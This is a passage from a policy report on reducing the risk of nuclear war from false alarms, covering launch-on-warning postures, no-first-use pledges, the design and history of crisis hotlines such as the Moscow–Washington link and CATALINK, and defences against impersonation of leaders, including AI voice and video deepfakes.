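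The Markey–Lieu bill, as introduced in 2017, also made an exception for a president who had determined that the enemy had already launched a nuclear strike. A president who believed a false alarm could therefore start a nuclear war without violating it.

### Keeping the promise and starting a war

If China's warning system wrongly reported fifty incoming American missiles and Chinese leaders launched before the missiles were due to land, China would have used nuclear weapons first without knowingly breaking its pledge. If the United States kept more warheads in storage or made its own pledge more credible, Chinese leaders might be more likely to doubt such a warning, but they could still launch.

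*The Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 textbook from the Chinese military's main research academy, said that launching after confirming an enemy's nuclear launch, but before the warheads exploded, would be consistent with no first use. China probably lacked the equipment to do this at the time.

China is now acquiring early-warning equipment. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) summarises the Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military, which assessed that China uses infrared satellites and large radars to detect incoming missiles and enable a counterstrike before they explode. Chinese writers call this "early warning counterstrike", and it is much the same as launch on warning. Cheng thinks China is probably adopting it for at least some of its silos, but nobody outside China knows how many. She quotes the analyst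 Hans Kristensen, who thinks such a posture would leave only a couple of minutes to deliberate.

The danger depends on how China checks its warnings. Richter and Tom think China probably lacks a firm rule requiring two independent kinds of sensor to agree. Chinese researchers have worked on software that combines readings from several sensors into a single assessment, sometimes using machine learning. Some hope AI will separate real alarms from false ones without slowing the response. Officers who saw only the combined assessment could not tell whether two sensors had agreed.

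The priorities in Chinese writing are also somewhat worrying. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical works on AI, in which the main concern was false negatives, which in early warning means missing a real attack. They also note that a senior researcher in China's missile force recently received praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

This evidence is indirect, because technical papers show what researchers are interested in, not what officers must do before a launch. Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders cannot judge the procedures with high confidence. Some Chinese experts are aware of the danger. One wrote in the military's newspaper in 2021 that the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 were a reason not to automate retaliation.

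A real attack could cause the same mistake. If American forces fired conventional missiles at Chinese bases during a war over Taiwan, Chinese officers might take them for nuclear ones. A nuclear launch in response would be first use even though every sensor had worked correctly.

The most direct remedy is a rule of not launching until a nuclear weapon has exploded. An explosion produces a flash, a shock wave and radiation, which different instruments can detect. A software fault might produce a false missile track, and someone might forge an order, but neither could easily reproduce all of these effects. US GPS satellites already carry detectors for nuclear explosions. Officials would still have to work out who was responsible, particularly after a single explosion, but the rule would keep them from responding to an attack that never happened.

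Unlike a pledge, this rule of waiting for an explosion would protect a state against its own false alarms just as well if rivals didn't believe it or didn't know about it.

A state that waits out an attack before retaliating may lose some of its weapons. As an invented example, suppose a state has 300 missiles in silos and 60 on submarines or hidden trucks, and a surprise attack would destroy nine-tenths of the missiles in silos and a third of the others. The state could fire up to 360 missiles if it launched on warning, but only 70 if it waited. Seventy would still be enough for a terrible retaliation, but a rival with good missile defences might wonder how many would get through. That rival might therefore consider an attack less reckless than it would if it expected the state to launch on warning.

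The first explosion might also kill the leaders or cut their links to the missile force. To retaliate after that, a state would need surviving leaders with the authority to give the order, or officers who had received that authority in advance. Giving officers this authority in advance creates a risk of an unauthorised or mistaken launch. Cheng doubts that Xi Jinping would do so, because Xi has centralised power and is concerned about the military's reliability. The Soviet "preliminary command" partly addressed the problem by opening the links to the missile force before the first explosion.

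The United States could probably wait out a nuclear attack before retaliating. The Atlantic Council notes that American strategy already calls for enough forces to survive a large attack even if they are not on alert, and submarines meet much of that need. Waiting would be harder for China because it has built hundreds of new silos. Building more submarines and mobile missiles would make waiting less risky, but it would take years and make China's arsenal look more threatening in the meantime.

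The United States also influences how much China would lose by waiting for better evidence. The more American missiles and defences threaten China's ability to retaliate, the greater that loss would be. This may be the best reason for the United States to back a pledge with changes to its forces. Those changes would give Chinese leaders less to lose by waiting, even if they still distrusted the promise.

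States might not want to publicise a decision to wait, because missiles in silos would deter less if rivals knew they would stay there during an attack. A government could keep the equipment for launch on warning, say little about its intentions, and privately instruct its officers to wait. Secrecy would preserve most of the deterrent effect, but rivals would still fear a hasty launch and might act hastily themselves.

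### The case against an American pledge

The oldest objection is that the threat of nuclear first use helps deter conventional attack. Pacific Forum argues that China's proposed treaty neglects the core purpose of deterrence, which is to make an attacker fear consequences worse than anything it could gain. When the Obama administration considered no first use in 2010, it worried that it might need the nuclear threat to deter a North Korean invasion of South Korea, perhaps supported by chemical and biological weapons.

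Steve Fetter and Jon Wolfsthal, who both worked in the Obama White House, reply in *No First Use and Credible Deterrence* (2018) that using nuclear weapons first would hardly ever be in America's interest. Russia, China and North Korea are the countries most likely to fight a major war against an American ally, and all three could respond with nuclear weapons. A threat to start such an exchange is hard to believe, and conventional forces can deter most attacks at much lower risk. Mount reports that most of the American defence community regards first use as "virtually unthinkable".

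The reply was easier to defend when American conventional superiority was clearer. According to Foreign Affairs, some American policymakers, including Colby, now acknowledge that the country may need to rely more on nuclear weapons because its conventional resources have declined. But weaker conventional forces do not make nuclear retaliation any less likely. Zhao doubts that Americans who are increasingly reluctant to fight a conventional war over Taiwan would accept a nuclear one, and recommends spending the money on conventional weapons. On this point, supporters of a pledge have the better argument, provided those weapons are actually bought.

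Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Commitment Trap* (2000) that threatening a nuclear response to chemical or biological attacks could trap a president. If such an attack happened anyway, the president might feel obliged to use nuclear weapons to keep American threats credible, even if a conventional response would have been better.

Allies are a more serious obstacle. When the Biden administration consulted them about its nuclear policy, it received broad and strong objections to no first use, including from allies in Asia. They feared that a pledge would weaken deterrence or embolden their adversaries. *Sole Purpose Is Not No First Use* (Narang and Panda, 2021) explains that adversaries pay more attention to what American weapons can do, while allies listen closely to what the United States says because their survival may depend on it. A pledge without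 changes to American forces could therefore worry allies without reassuring China.

Sagan replies in *The Case for No First Use* (2009) that the United States could consult its allies first and make clear that, even with a no-first-use pledge, it would still respond to a nuclear attack on any of them. This is a good answer for an ally that fears a nuclear strike, but an ally that fears invasion would need conventional forces to stop the invading army, so the United States would do better to strengthen those forces before it made a pledge. Mount adds that the Biden administration never worked out a clear version of no first use or sole purpose, so the allies were objecting to something fairly vague. They might respond differently to exact wording that came with more troops and missiles, or they might dislike it just as much.

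Critics also fear that a pledge would spread nuclear weapons, because an ally that lost confidence in American protection might build its own. Sagan argues that a pledge could instead slow their spread. When the world's strongest military power says it needs nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats, it helps officials in weaker countries make the same case. Both effects are plausible and hard to measure. The danger from allies seems more immediate, but their decisions probably depend more on whether they expect the United States to fight for them at all than on the wording of its nuclear policy.

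These objections are in some tension. If Chinese and Russian leaders did not believe an American pledge, it could do little to weaken their fear of American nuclear weapons. If they did believe it, deterrence might suffer, but they would also have more reason to doubt a false warning. Critics can reasonably argue that a pledge would slightly weaken deterrence or that it would achieve little, but not that the same adversary would both ignore it and be emboldened by it.

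A president might also have to withdraw the pledge during a crisis. Mount reports that many American experts fear this could damage American credibility or cause inadvertent escalation, since a rival would probably read the withdrawal as preparation for a nuclear strike. A government could reduce the danger by making only pledges that its conventional forces and war plans already allowed it to keep. It could also make changes that take months to undo, such as retiring a type of missile. A rival would find these changes more convincing because they are hard to reverse, but many of the pledge's opponents would object to them for the same reason.

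## Setting up a channel

Two governments that want to question each other during a nuclear scare need a working line before the scare begins. They have to decide who will use it, whether it will carry text or voice, and whether other states can join. They also have to choose routes for the signal and arrange staffing and testing. The Moscow–Washington hotline, officially the Direct Communications Link, is the oldest and best-documented example.

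### Why Moscow and Washington wanted a hotline

The Soviet Union publicly suggested a hotline in 1954, and Thomas Schelling proposed one in 1958, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a detailed history on a specialist blog. American diplomats and officers reportedly disliked the idea of a president talking to the Russians without their knowledge. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 overcame their resistance. Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode Nikita Khrushchev's first settlement offer, a message of about 3,000 words. Moscow sent a tougher message before the White House had finished its reply. The two leaders ended up communicating through the media.

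Two months later, the United States proposed a direct link. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, which reproduces a State Department account, the United States held that the two sides should generally keep the link for military crises that moved too fast for normal diplomacy, but did not need to list every permitted use in advance. Negotiators signed the agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August.

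The agreement required each government to keep its end running and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it did not require either leader to send or answer messages. *Close Calls* (Taylor and Bean, 2022) suggests that this omission was a compromise, because both sides worried that a hotline might weaken deterrence.

### Whom to connect

The Moscow–Washington link serves the two heads of government, who can order their forces to stand down and can make commitments that the other side will take seriously. But leaders are hard to reach at short notice and rarely know where a particular bomber is.

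*Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications* (Wehsener and Mishra, 2023) summarises a London workshop where some participants thought that lines between military units often worked better than political ones, because lives immediately depended on them. Their example was the line that American and Russian forces used to stay out of each other's way in Syria. A commander can explain an exercise or a stray aircraft, but cannot credibly promise that the government isn't planning an attack. Foreign ministries are better placed to explain policy and keep a conversation going for days, but they are further from both the forces and the final decision.

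Who needs to talk depends on the kind of error. A call between commanders may be enough if software has misread a bomber exercise, but if analysts have found what looks like an order for a surprise attack, only someone close to the leader can say much about it. Governments that can afford it should probably have lines at several levels, with a rule about which one carries the official position.

The officers who staff the line also need authority to share information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes a workshop in Geneva where David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, stressed the importance of delegating authority in advance. An officer who must ask the capital before answering a simple question will be slow, however good the equipment is. A government could decide beforehand which facts its duty officers may confirm without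 asking, such as whether a missile test is under way.

### Text or voice

The Moscow–Washington hotline was designed for written messages. Its planners feared that a phone call would press a leader to respond on the spot, whereas a written message allowed time to consult advisers and left a record of the exact words. Each side writes in its own language and the receiving side translates, so the US president's own translators decide how to render a Russian phrase.

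Another reason was that engineers in the 1960s could hardly encrypt speech well enough for heads of government. Better methods arrived in the 1970s, but they were national secrets that neither side could share.

Text was slower than speech but much faster than the methods used in 1962. The first teleprinters handled 66 words a minute, so Khrushchev's 3,000-word message would have taken about 45 minutes to send, plus time for translation.

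On a voice link, a leader can ask a follow-up question immediately, and two people who have spoken before may find it easier to trust each other. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement Between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1993) records that Britain and Russia agreed in November 1992 on secure telephone links between Downing Street and the Kremlin. Washington and Moscow also have a separate voice link, which dates from a 1990 agreement. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*, they use it for routine calls, which they usually schedule in advance so that interpreters can attend.

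AI has probably strengthened the case for text over voice, because an impostor with a cloned voice can exploit the familiarity that makes a call persuasive, though written messages also need to be authenticated. A sensible arrangement would be to send the official position in writing and follow it with a call if there is time.

### Two states or many

Nearly every existing hotline connects two parties. Taylor and Bean list 13 agreements made between 1966 and 2018, involving 12 countries and NATO. The Institute for Security and Technology, a California non-profit, points out that no hotline links several nuclear-armed states at once, and that some pairs have no direct line. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, so giving each pair its own line would take a lot of diplomacy.

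A crisis over Taiwan or Kashmir could easily involve three nuclear powers. If the United States reassured China and Russia over separate lines, neither could be sure that the other had received the same message. A shared channel would let all three read the same words at the same time.

However, two governments can agree on a design more easily than nine, and a leader may concede more in private. A state could also send identical text over several two-way lines, which would provide most of the benefit of a shared channel if the recipients were willing to compare what they had received. A shared channel seems worth having, but rivals with no working line between them should not wait for it before setting one up.

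### Routes and encryption

The original hotline ran by cable under the Atlantic from Washington to London, then through Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco, served as a backup. The backup was necessary because a Danish bulldozer operator once cut the cable near Copenhagen and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up.

In 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits. FAS's *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* specifies that the United States would provide one circuit through Intelsat, a commercial system, and the Soviet Union would provide the other through its own Molniya satellites. The satellite link entered service in January 1978. The radio circuit closed, but the cable stayed as a backup.

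A 1984 agreement added fax machines, which could send maps and photographs as well as text, and the teleprinters shut down in 1988. Since January 2008, the link has been a dedicated computer network running over two satellite connections and a fibre-optic cable. Leaders' messages travel by email, and the operators coordinate through a chat program.

The encryption was simple and very strong. Each side punched a long random sequence of ones and zeros onto paper tape and sent a copy to the other side by courier, through its embassy. To encrypt a message, the machine compared each digit with the next digit on the tape and sent a 0 if they matched and a 1 if they didn't.

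| | Digits |
|---|---|
| Message | 1 0 1 1 |
| Random tape | 0 1 1 0 |
| What travels down the cable | 1 1 0 1 |

The receiving machine repeated the comparison with its own copy of the tape, which turned 1101 back into 1011. An eavesdropper without the tape could learn nothing about the content, since every possible message of that length was equally consistent with the digits on the cable. This security holds only if the tape is truly random, stays secret and is never used twice, so operators destroyed each tape after use.

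The method also suited two governments that distrusted each other. A Norwegian firm sold the cipher machines commercially for about $1,000, so neither side had to reveal its own secret techniques. But the method required a constant supply of fresh tape, which couriers had to carry to the other country.

Using several routes protects the link against a cut cable or a failed satellite, but not against every kind of attack. Both ends depend on terminals in or near the capitals and on ground stations that an enemy could find. *Last Chance* (Nautilus Institute, Stanley Center for Peace and Security, and Technology for Global Security, 2020) quotes a 1987 warning by Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, that the hotline could work in a nuclear war only if both sides refrained from attacking national capitals. The strategist Desmond Ball, cited by Taylor and Bean, similarly thought the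 link would almost certainly fail if leaders needed it to control or end a nuclear war. The hotline is much better suited to the period before anyone has used a nuclear weapon.

A cyber attack could come earlier. Intact satellites and cables are useless if an intruder has disabled the computers at either end. The change from teleprinters to commercial email software presumably gave intruders more to attack. A government can reduce this risk by keeping the network separate from the internet and retaining an older, simpler backup.

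### Staff and tests

The main American terminal is in the Pentagon's National Military Command Center. Six teams of two work eight-hour shifts, each under an officer who serves as the presidential translator. When a real message arrives, the staff lock the doors and report directly to the president. The translator reads the message and decides whether to telephone the president with an immediate oral translation or send a rough written one first. State Department translators later help produce the final version.

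The hotline's equipment was good, but the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wrongly assumed that the line ended at the White House. When the first Soviet message arrived in June 1967, he discovered that it ended at the Pentagon. He ordered a quick connection to the White House, which later got its own terminal. In 1985 a presidential directive required two people to take part in sending any message, so that nobody could release one by accident.

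The operators test the link every hour, Washington on even hours and Moscow on odd ones. On the first day, the Americans sent "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back", followed by the numerals, and the Soviets sent a poetic description of the sunset over Moscow. Test messages still avoid politics and usually consist of poems, short stories or passages about nature and art, so that nobody mistakes one for a signal.

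Hourly tests reveal a broken circuit within about an hour and keep translators in practice, but they don't show whether a president could be reached in time or would know what to write. Governments could test that too, by having senior officials exchange practice messages about an invented false alarm. These rehearsals would be awkward to arrange between rivals, but they would probably expose more problems than another year of routine tests.

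### What still works after New START

The other existing lines differ from the Moscow–Washington hotline in who uses them and how often.

| Channel | Who uses it | Form | Agreed or in use since | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | The two presidents | Text | 1963 | Does not depend on New START; no sign that either side has ended it |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | The US State Department and the Russian defence ministry | Written notices | 1987 | The American centre is still staffed, but New START notices have lost their legal basis |
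| US–China presidential line | The two presidents | Voice | 1998 | Apparently still in place |
| US–China defence line | The two defence ministries | Voice | 2008 | Apparently still in place, though use depends heavily on relations |
| India–Pakistan military line | The directors of military operations | Voice | 1971 | Working in May 2025, when the two sides used it to arrange a ceasefire |
| India–Pakistan foreign ministry line | The two foreign secretaries | Voice | 2004 | Apparently still in place, but in need of modernisation |

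The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers may do the most to prevent false alarms. Officials below heads of government use them to exchange routine notices, especially those that arms control treaties require. If Russian officers know that an American test missile will fly on Tuesday, they have an innocent explanation when a radar detects it. The notice arrives before the alarm, so it doesn't take up any of the few minutes a president has to decide. An attacker could send a false notice, but announcing one missile would do little to disguise an attack involving hundreds.

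Governments can also add functions to a centre that already has staff on duty. In 2013, the White House announced that the United States and Russia would use their centres to ask each other about serious cyber incidents. They also added a voice line between senior cyber officials to the secure system that carries the hotline, according to a White House statement quoted by the Atlantic Council. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith's *Executive Agreements Database* lists a separate agreement on that system, which entered into force on 30 October 2008.

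The hotline and the centres rest on separate agreements, so New START's expiry on 5 February 2026 did not end them, but it removed a major reason for routine messages. Much of that traffic had presumably stopped already, because Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

Missile launch notices are the most important exception. On the day New START expired, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko argued in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026) that both countries should keep sending them. A 1988 agreement, independent of New START and with no expiry date, requires at least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range missiles from land or submarines. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep observing that agreement, but public evidence does not make clear whether both sides have done so since February 2026.

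In August 2026, the United States, Ukraine and 39 other countries called for advance notice of ballistic missile launches (Шульга, *США, Україна та ще 39 країн закликали заздалегідь інформувати про пуски*). The Russian foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as untenable, according to the Russian state outlet RT. The dismissal is discouraging, but it doesn't show that Russia has stopped notifying the United States of launches, because a government can reject a public appeal and still honour a private obligation.

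There are some signs that the United States and Russia remain in contact. An Institute for Security and Technology list of participants in a 2026 programme includes an official from the State Department's risk reduction centre. *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026) reports that, on the day New START expired, the United States announced that it was resuming military dialogue with Russia. These contacts do not replace the treaty's inspections or limits, but the two countries could build on them.

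The US–China lines are less dependable. China suspended several military contacts in August 2022, and the two governments agreed to restore them in November 2023. Taylor and Bean mention American diplomats' warnings that China disdains hotlines, which it may see as making risky American behaviour safer. Xi Jinping was more positive at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, where he called for open channels and early consultation on sensitive issues (Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*). Regularly testing the defence line and sending launch notices over it would be a modest way to act on that call.

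India and Pakistan are more used to routine contact, because their military operations staffs have traditionally spoken every week. Some participants in the London workshop wanted the two countries to modernise the foreign secretaries' line before trying anything more ambitious. Taylor and Bean describe another proposal, for a secure, round-the-clock line between the two countries' top nuclear command bodies. If it worked, India and Pakistan could later use it for missile test notices and annual data exchanges. Starting with a narrow purpose seems wise, since neither government would have to accept the whole plan at once.

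### CATALINK

The Institute for Security and Technology wants to build CATALINK, a system that would let leaders of nuclear-armed states send each other text messages even if power grids, satellites and the internet had failed. It would supplement existing hotlines.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) divides the CATALINK system into three parts. A leader's staff would type a message on a small device called the Puck, which would encrypt it. The Broker would then route the message over ordinary networks if they worked, and otherwise over a backup network called ROCCS, the Resilient Omni-Frequency Crisis Communications System. The recipient's Puck would decrypt it.

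The Puck would be a very simple computer, because a device with fewer parts and less code has fewer places for a fault or a spy's software to hide. The original design, in *Last Chance*, specifies an open processor standard that anyone can inspect and a core operating system with a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. Such a proof is valuable, but it cannot show that a factory built the chip honestly or that the specification covered every danger.

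Each government would build its own Pucks from the published design, with parts from suppliers it trusted. Two leaders could not message each other until they or their representatives had met to exchange encryption keys. As with the old system of couriers and paper tape, the drawback is that rivals must cooperate before a crisis to be able to use the system during one.

ROCCS would be a mesh network, in which scattered devices pass data to one another. If one device fails, the message takes another path. Mesh networks have worked after disasters. *Last Chance* notes that one was the only network available in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. But sending messages across an ocean during a nuclear war would be far harder than covering one city. The designers considered relays on ships, aircraft, balloons and small satellites, and thought ships would probably offer the best mix of resilience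 and freedom from regulation.

The network would run all the time because equipment left unused may fail in an emergency. Washington and Moscow test their hotline by exchanging poems for much the same reason. Constant encrypted traffic would also hide the timing of real messages, whereas eavesdroppers who saw a sudden burst on a silent network would know that leaders were talking.

CATALINK's designers estimated that it would take about ten minutes to start the Puck, write a message, send it over a slow radio link, and decrypt and translate it, if someone was ready at the other end. The two sides could save a good deal of time by writing and translating messages in advance, and could agree on their exact meaning while relations were calm. Even so, the system would be more useful for stopping a crisis from getting worse, or for ending a limited nuclear war, than for checking a missile warning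 in the seven minutes a president might have.

### What has been built, and what stands in the way

The public code repository, n2vi's *hotline*, contains working software that has exchanged a few messages. The repository describes the software as a proof of concept and "a long way from a product ready for real-world use". The European Leadership Network and the Institute for Security and Technology have said, more optimistically, that the project is past the conceptual stage and ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. Both descriptions can be true of the Puck's software, but ROCCS is much less advanced. *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025) still listed network design as future work, and there is no public sign that anyone has built the global network.

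The Swiss and German foreign ministries fund the project and support it politically. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, paid for the 2019 workshop that developed the design. This money has covered software, workshops and diplomacy, but a permanent network of ships or satellites would need far more, probably from the governments that used it.

No nuclear-armed state has publicly committed to adopting CATALINK. One obvious reason is distrust, especially of a project based in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology responds in *About CATALINK* that the code is open, that states would build their own devices, and that experts from around the world could try to break into the system before anyone relied on it. Chinese and Russian participants attended the London workshop in 2023, but two years later Steins still recommended seeking technical feedback from both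 countries.

These safeguards work better for the Puck than for ROCCS. A government can inspect and build its own Puck, but states would share ownership of ROCCS, so they would have to agree on who maintained it and who could repair a relay near a rival's coast. A network that could survive a nuclear war might also be useful for sending launch orders. Rivals would want some assurance that nobody was doing this, which would be hard to provide if all the traffic was encrypted.

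The project's supporters also disagree about who should have a Puck. The code repository reserves CATALINK for heads of government and their official successors, because confusion about who spoke for a country would defeat its purpose. Some participants in London thought it might be more useful between commanders, or wanted to offer it to states without nuclear weapons. Wider access would make CATALINK useful in more crises, but it would add keys to protect and people who might send a confusing message.

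Better technology cannot help if a government does not want to talk. Wehsener and Mishra report that some participants thought certain states might prefer to keep channels closed because the risk of war gives them leverage. Such a state would have little reason to set up a hotline that could reassure its rival.

The exercise at the Geneva workshop in February 2026 somewhat supports the case for a backup. Participants played the leaders of four fictional nuclear powers after damage to undersea cables had cut their internet and secure military links. As more systems failed, they struggled to tell deliberate deception from technical faults, and they turned to social media and public speeches, which the other players had trouble believing. But the organisers were CATALINK's developers, and nobody compared the exercise with one in which the players had the system. The exercise shows that losing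 contact is dangerous, which few people doubt, but it doesn't show how much CATALINK would help.

Most rivals would probably do better to start by staffing and testing the hotlines they already have. Governments that want to try CATALINK could start by building a few Pucks and connecting them over ordinary networks, without waiting for ROCCS. This would cost relatively little and show whether they were willing to exchange keys and practise together.

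## Proving who sent a message

A hotline is useful only if the officer who receives a message can tell that the other government sent it. Impostors have reached presidents and ministers many times, usually over ordinary phones and video calls, and most did not need AI.

### Leaders who talked to impostors

*Playing Telephone* (Walker 2022) lists 20 successful hoaxes on national leaders and other senior politicians between 2003 and 2022. The Russian comedy duo Vovan and Lexus made up to 14 of these. Many people suspect Russian intelligence of helping the pair, who deny it. Other hoaxers seem to have had no government backing. Two radio presenters in Miami reached Hugo Chávez by pretending to be Fidel Castro, then reached Castro by pretending to be Chávez.

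Walker describes the security lapses as "broadly procedural". In March 2022, someone claiming to work for the Ukrainian embassy emailed a British government department, which forwarded the email to the defence ministry. The defence secretary, Ben Wallace, then spoke to someone posing as Ukraine's prime minister. Most of the cases on the list became public when the pranksters posted recordings. An impostor who wanted secrets or a war would have kept quiet, so we cannot tell from the list how common such calls are.

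The most dangerous known hoax was probably a phone call on 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attacks on Mumbai. The caller claimed to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, and threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with military action. Pakistan kept its air force on "highest alert" for the next 24 hours, according to Reuters. A year later, investigators told Dawn that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant using a smuggled mobile phone in a Pakistani jail.

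The Philadelphia Inquirer (2008) reported that Pakistan's information minister had said the call came from a "verified official phone number" of the Indian foreign ministry. Indian officials replied that someone could have manipulated the number. Sheikh had first phoned Mukherjee's office posing as Zardari, and the investigators concluded that the call from the ministry's number was India's attempt to check. If they were right, Pakistan took a sensible Indian precaution as confirmation of a threat.

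The later cases differ in whether the impostor used AI.

| When | Target | Claimed identity | AI? | How the impostor made contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Andrzej Duda, then president of Poland | António Guterres, UN secretary-general | No | A Polish official at the UN mission authorised a phone call |
| November 2022 | Duda again | Emmanuel Macron, president of France | No | Phone call, by a route that Polish services had to investigate |
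| September 2024 | Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee | Dmytro Kuleba, former Ukrainian foreign minister | Probably, for live video | Email, then a Zoom call |
| June 2025 | Three foreign ministers, a US senator and a governor | Marco Rubio, US secretary of state | Yes, for the voice | Texts and voicemails, partly through the Signal app |
| 2026 | Three OpenAI officials | Rustem Umerov, head of Ukraine's foreign intelligence service | None reported | A real Ukrainian official offered to arrange a video call |

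The Institute for Security and Technology has cited the Guterres call as a deepfake, but CTV News identified the caller as Vladimir Kuznetsov, the "Vovan" of the duo, and did not mention AI. According to The Moscow Times (2020), Duda joked afterwards that the voice was very similar but that the real Guterres could not pronounce "żubrówka", a Polish vodka, that well.

The fake Macron call is more worrying because it came on the night a missile hit a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Reuters' *Russian prankster impersonating Macron spoke to Poland's Duda after blast* (2022) describes a seven-and-a-half-minute recording in which the caller attempts a French accent. Duda told him about the missile and Poland's plan to request NATO consultations, according to Newstalk ZB. Duda's office said he became suspicious of the caller's manner and ended the call. A more hostile impostor could have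 told Duda that France had proof of a deliberate Russian attack.

AI makes this kind of suspicion less likely. A Senate notice quoted in Dark Reading's *Elaborate Deepfake Operation Takes a Meeting With US Senator* said the fake Kuleba looked and sounded as he had in past encounters. *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a Zoom call in which an AI version of Singapore's prime minister was used to help steal US$3.8 million. But an American official quoted in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) said the Rubio messages had failed and called them "not very sophisticated".

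The OpenAI case suggests that a trusted introduction can help an impersonator more than a convincing imitation. UA.News' *Russian pranksters impersonated Umerov and deceived OpenAI executives* reports that the fake Umerov kept his camera off for the whole call, and that two of the three officials said they had met the real one. Biddle (2026), in *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters*, notes that both had held senior posts at the Pentagon. They presumably trusted the caller because someone they had reason to trust had arranged the meeting.

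None of these impostors got onto a government hotline, which would be much harder. But an impostor does not need the hotline if a leader will act on a call to a mobile phone. Governments could agree that nothing a leader hears on an ordinary call counts as an official message until it is confirmed over the hotline.

### How the defences work

Encryption hides a message but does not by itself prove who sent it. In the earlier illustration of the Moscow–Washington cipher, the message 1011 travelled down the cable as 1101. Without the secret tape, someone who controlled the cable could change the last digit and pass on 1100, which the receiver would decode as 1010 with no sign that anything was wrong. If the intruder could guess the wording of a standard message, they could even replace it with another of the same length.

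Digital signatures let a government check that a message came from its rival. Each government creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps one private and gives the other, the public key, to its rival. The sender's device uses the private key and the text to calculate a signature, which the rival checks with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the text, and nobody can practically produce a valid signature without the private key.

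As with CATALINK, the two sides should exchange keys in person before a crisis. An impostor who substituted their own public key at the start could sign convincing messages from then on. A government also needs a way to cancel a key quickly if a device goes missing. NIST, the US standards agency, requires this in its login rules, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues), finalised in July 2025.

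A message can have a valid signature but be out of date. Suppose Russia truthfully signs "we have launched nothing" on Monday, and an intruder records the message and sends it again during an attack on Friday. To guard against this, the United States can put a new random number in each question and accept only a signed answer that repeats it.

One-time codes offer some of the same protection over an ordinary phone. Two governments could hold identical lists of codes, read out the next one on each call and cross it off. This is safer than a single secret phrase, which an eavesdropper could reuse. However, an impostor could phone both capitals at once, ask Moscow for its code and read it to Washington. NIST does not consider manually entered codes resistant to such a relay. A signature that also covers the identity of the connection is resistant because it would be invalid on any other connection.

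Calling back needs no cryptography. In a 2026 campaign against deepfake scams, Interpol advised people to end a suspicious call and contact the supposed caller on a number they already trusted (Cyprus Mail's *Police warn of AI deepfake scams as relatives, friends impersonated*, 2026). Umerov gave similar advice that October. After people contacted diplomats in his name, he told the diplomats to check only through official channels (UNN's *Unknown individuals are attempting to obtain information about Ukraine’s international negotiations*).

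A call-back helped in 2008, when the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, phoned Mukherjee in the middle of the night and he told her that he had not called Zardari. But a call-back takes time, and someone senior has to answer. The caller must also take the number from their government's own records, since the one on the screen may be false. The Indian check in 2008 suggests that the caller should also begin by saying that the call is only a check.

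### Whether to scan the sender

In *Securing the Signal*, Steins (2025) proposes that every crisis communication device authenticate the sender with a biometric scan, an automated check of a physical characteristic. Each country could choose which type of scan to use, or combine several, to suit its own standards. Steins would also allow preset codes for messages such as "No launch detected", to make misreading less likely.

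The table compares Steins's ratings with the NIST rules, which cover logging in to online services rather than hotlines.

| Type | Security | Ease of use across states | Risk of misuse | NIST rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voiceprint | Medium | High | High | Forbidden |
| Retina or iris | High | Medium | Low | Iris allowed alongside a physical device; the system should detect fakes |
| Fingerprint | Medium to high | High | Medium to low | Allowed alongside a physical device; the system should detect fakes |
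| Face | Medium | Medium | Medium | Allowed alongside a physical device; the system must detect fakes |

Steins rates voiceprints as the type most open to misuse but still lists them as an option. Walker also suggested voice recognition software in 2022. That advice looks outdated now that scammers can clone a voice from short recordings. Hotline designers should probably rule voiceprints out, since it would be strange to accept weaker evidence for a message about nuclear war than NIST accepts for an ordinary login.

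Even a perfect biometric scan proves little to the other side. A scanner in Washington might confirm that the right official was at the device, but Moscow would receive only data reporting a match. Unless the data were signed with a cryptographic key, an intruder could send the same report without scanning anyone. Biometric checks on a hotline therefore depend on cryptographic signatures, which can work without biometrics.

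Scans can also reject the right person. NIST recommends that systems reject genuine users less than 5% of the time, and requires a false match rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 for impostors who make no special effort. A rejected official can usually try again, but a leader who is dead, injured or out of reach cannot. A hotline would therefore need several authorised people and a way to send messages without a scan, but an intruder would probably attack whichever method was weakest. If an official's iris data is stolen, the government also cannot replace the iris as it could a stolen key.

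Steins acknowledges that states may object on privacy grounds and that rivals may find mutual checks intrusive. Comparing the scan on the sender's own device, as NIST recommends, would remove much of this problem because no government would have to give a rival its leader's biometric data.

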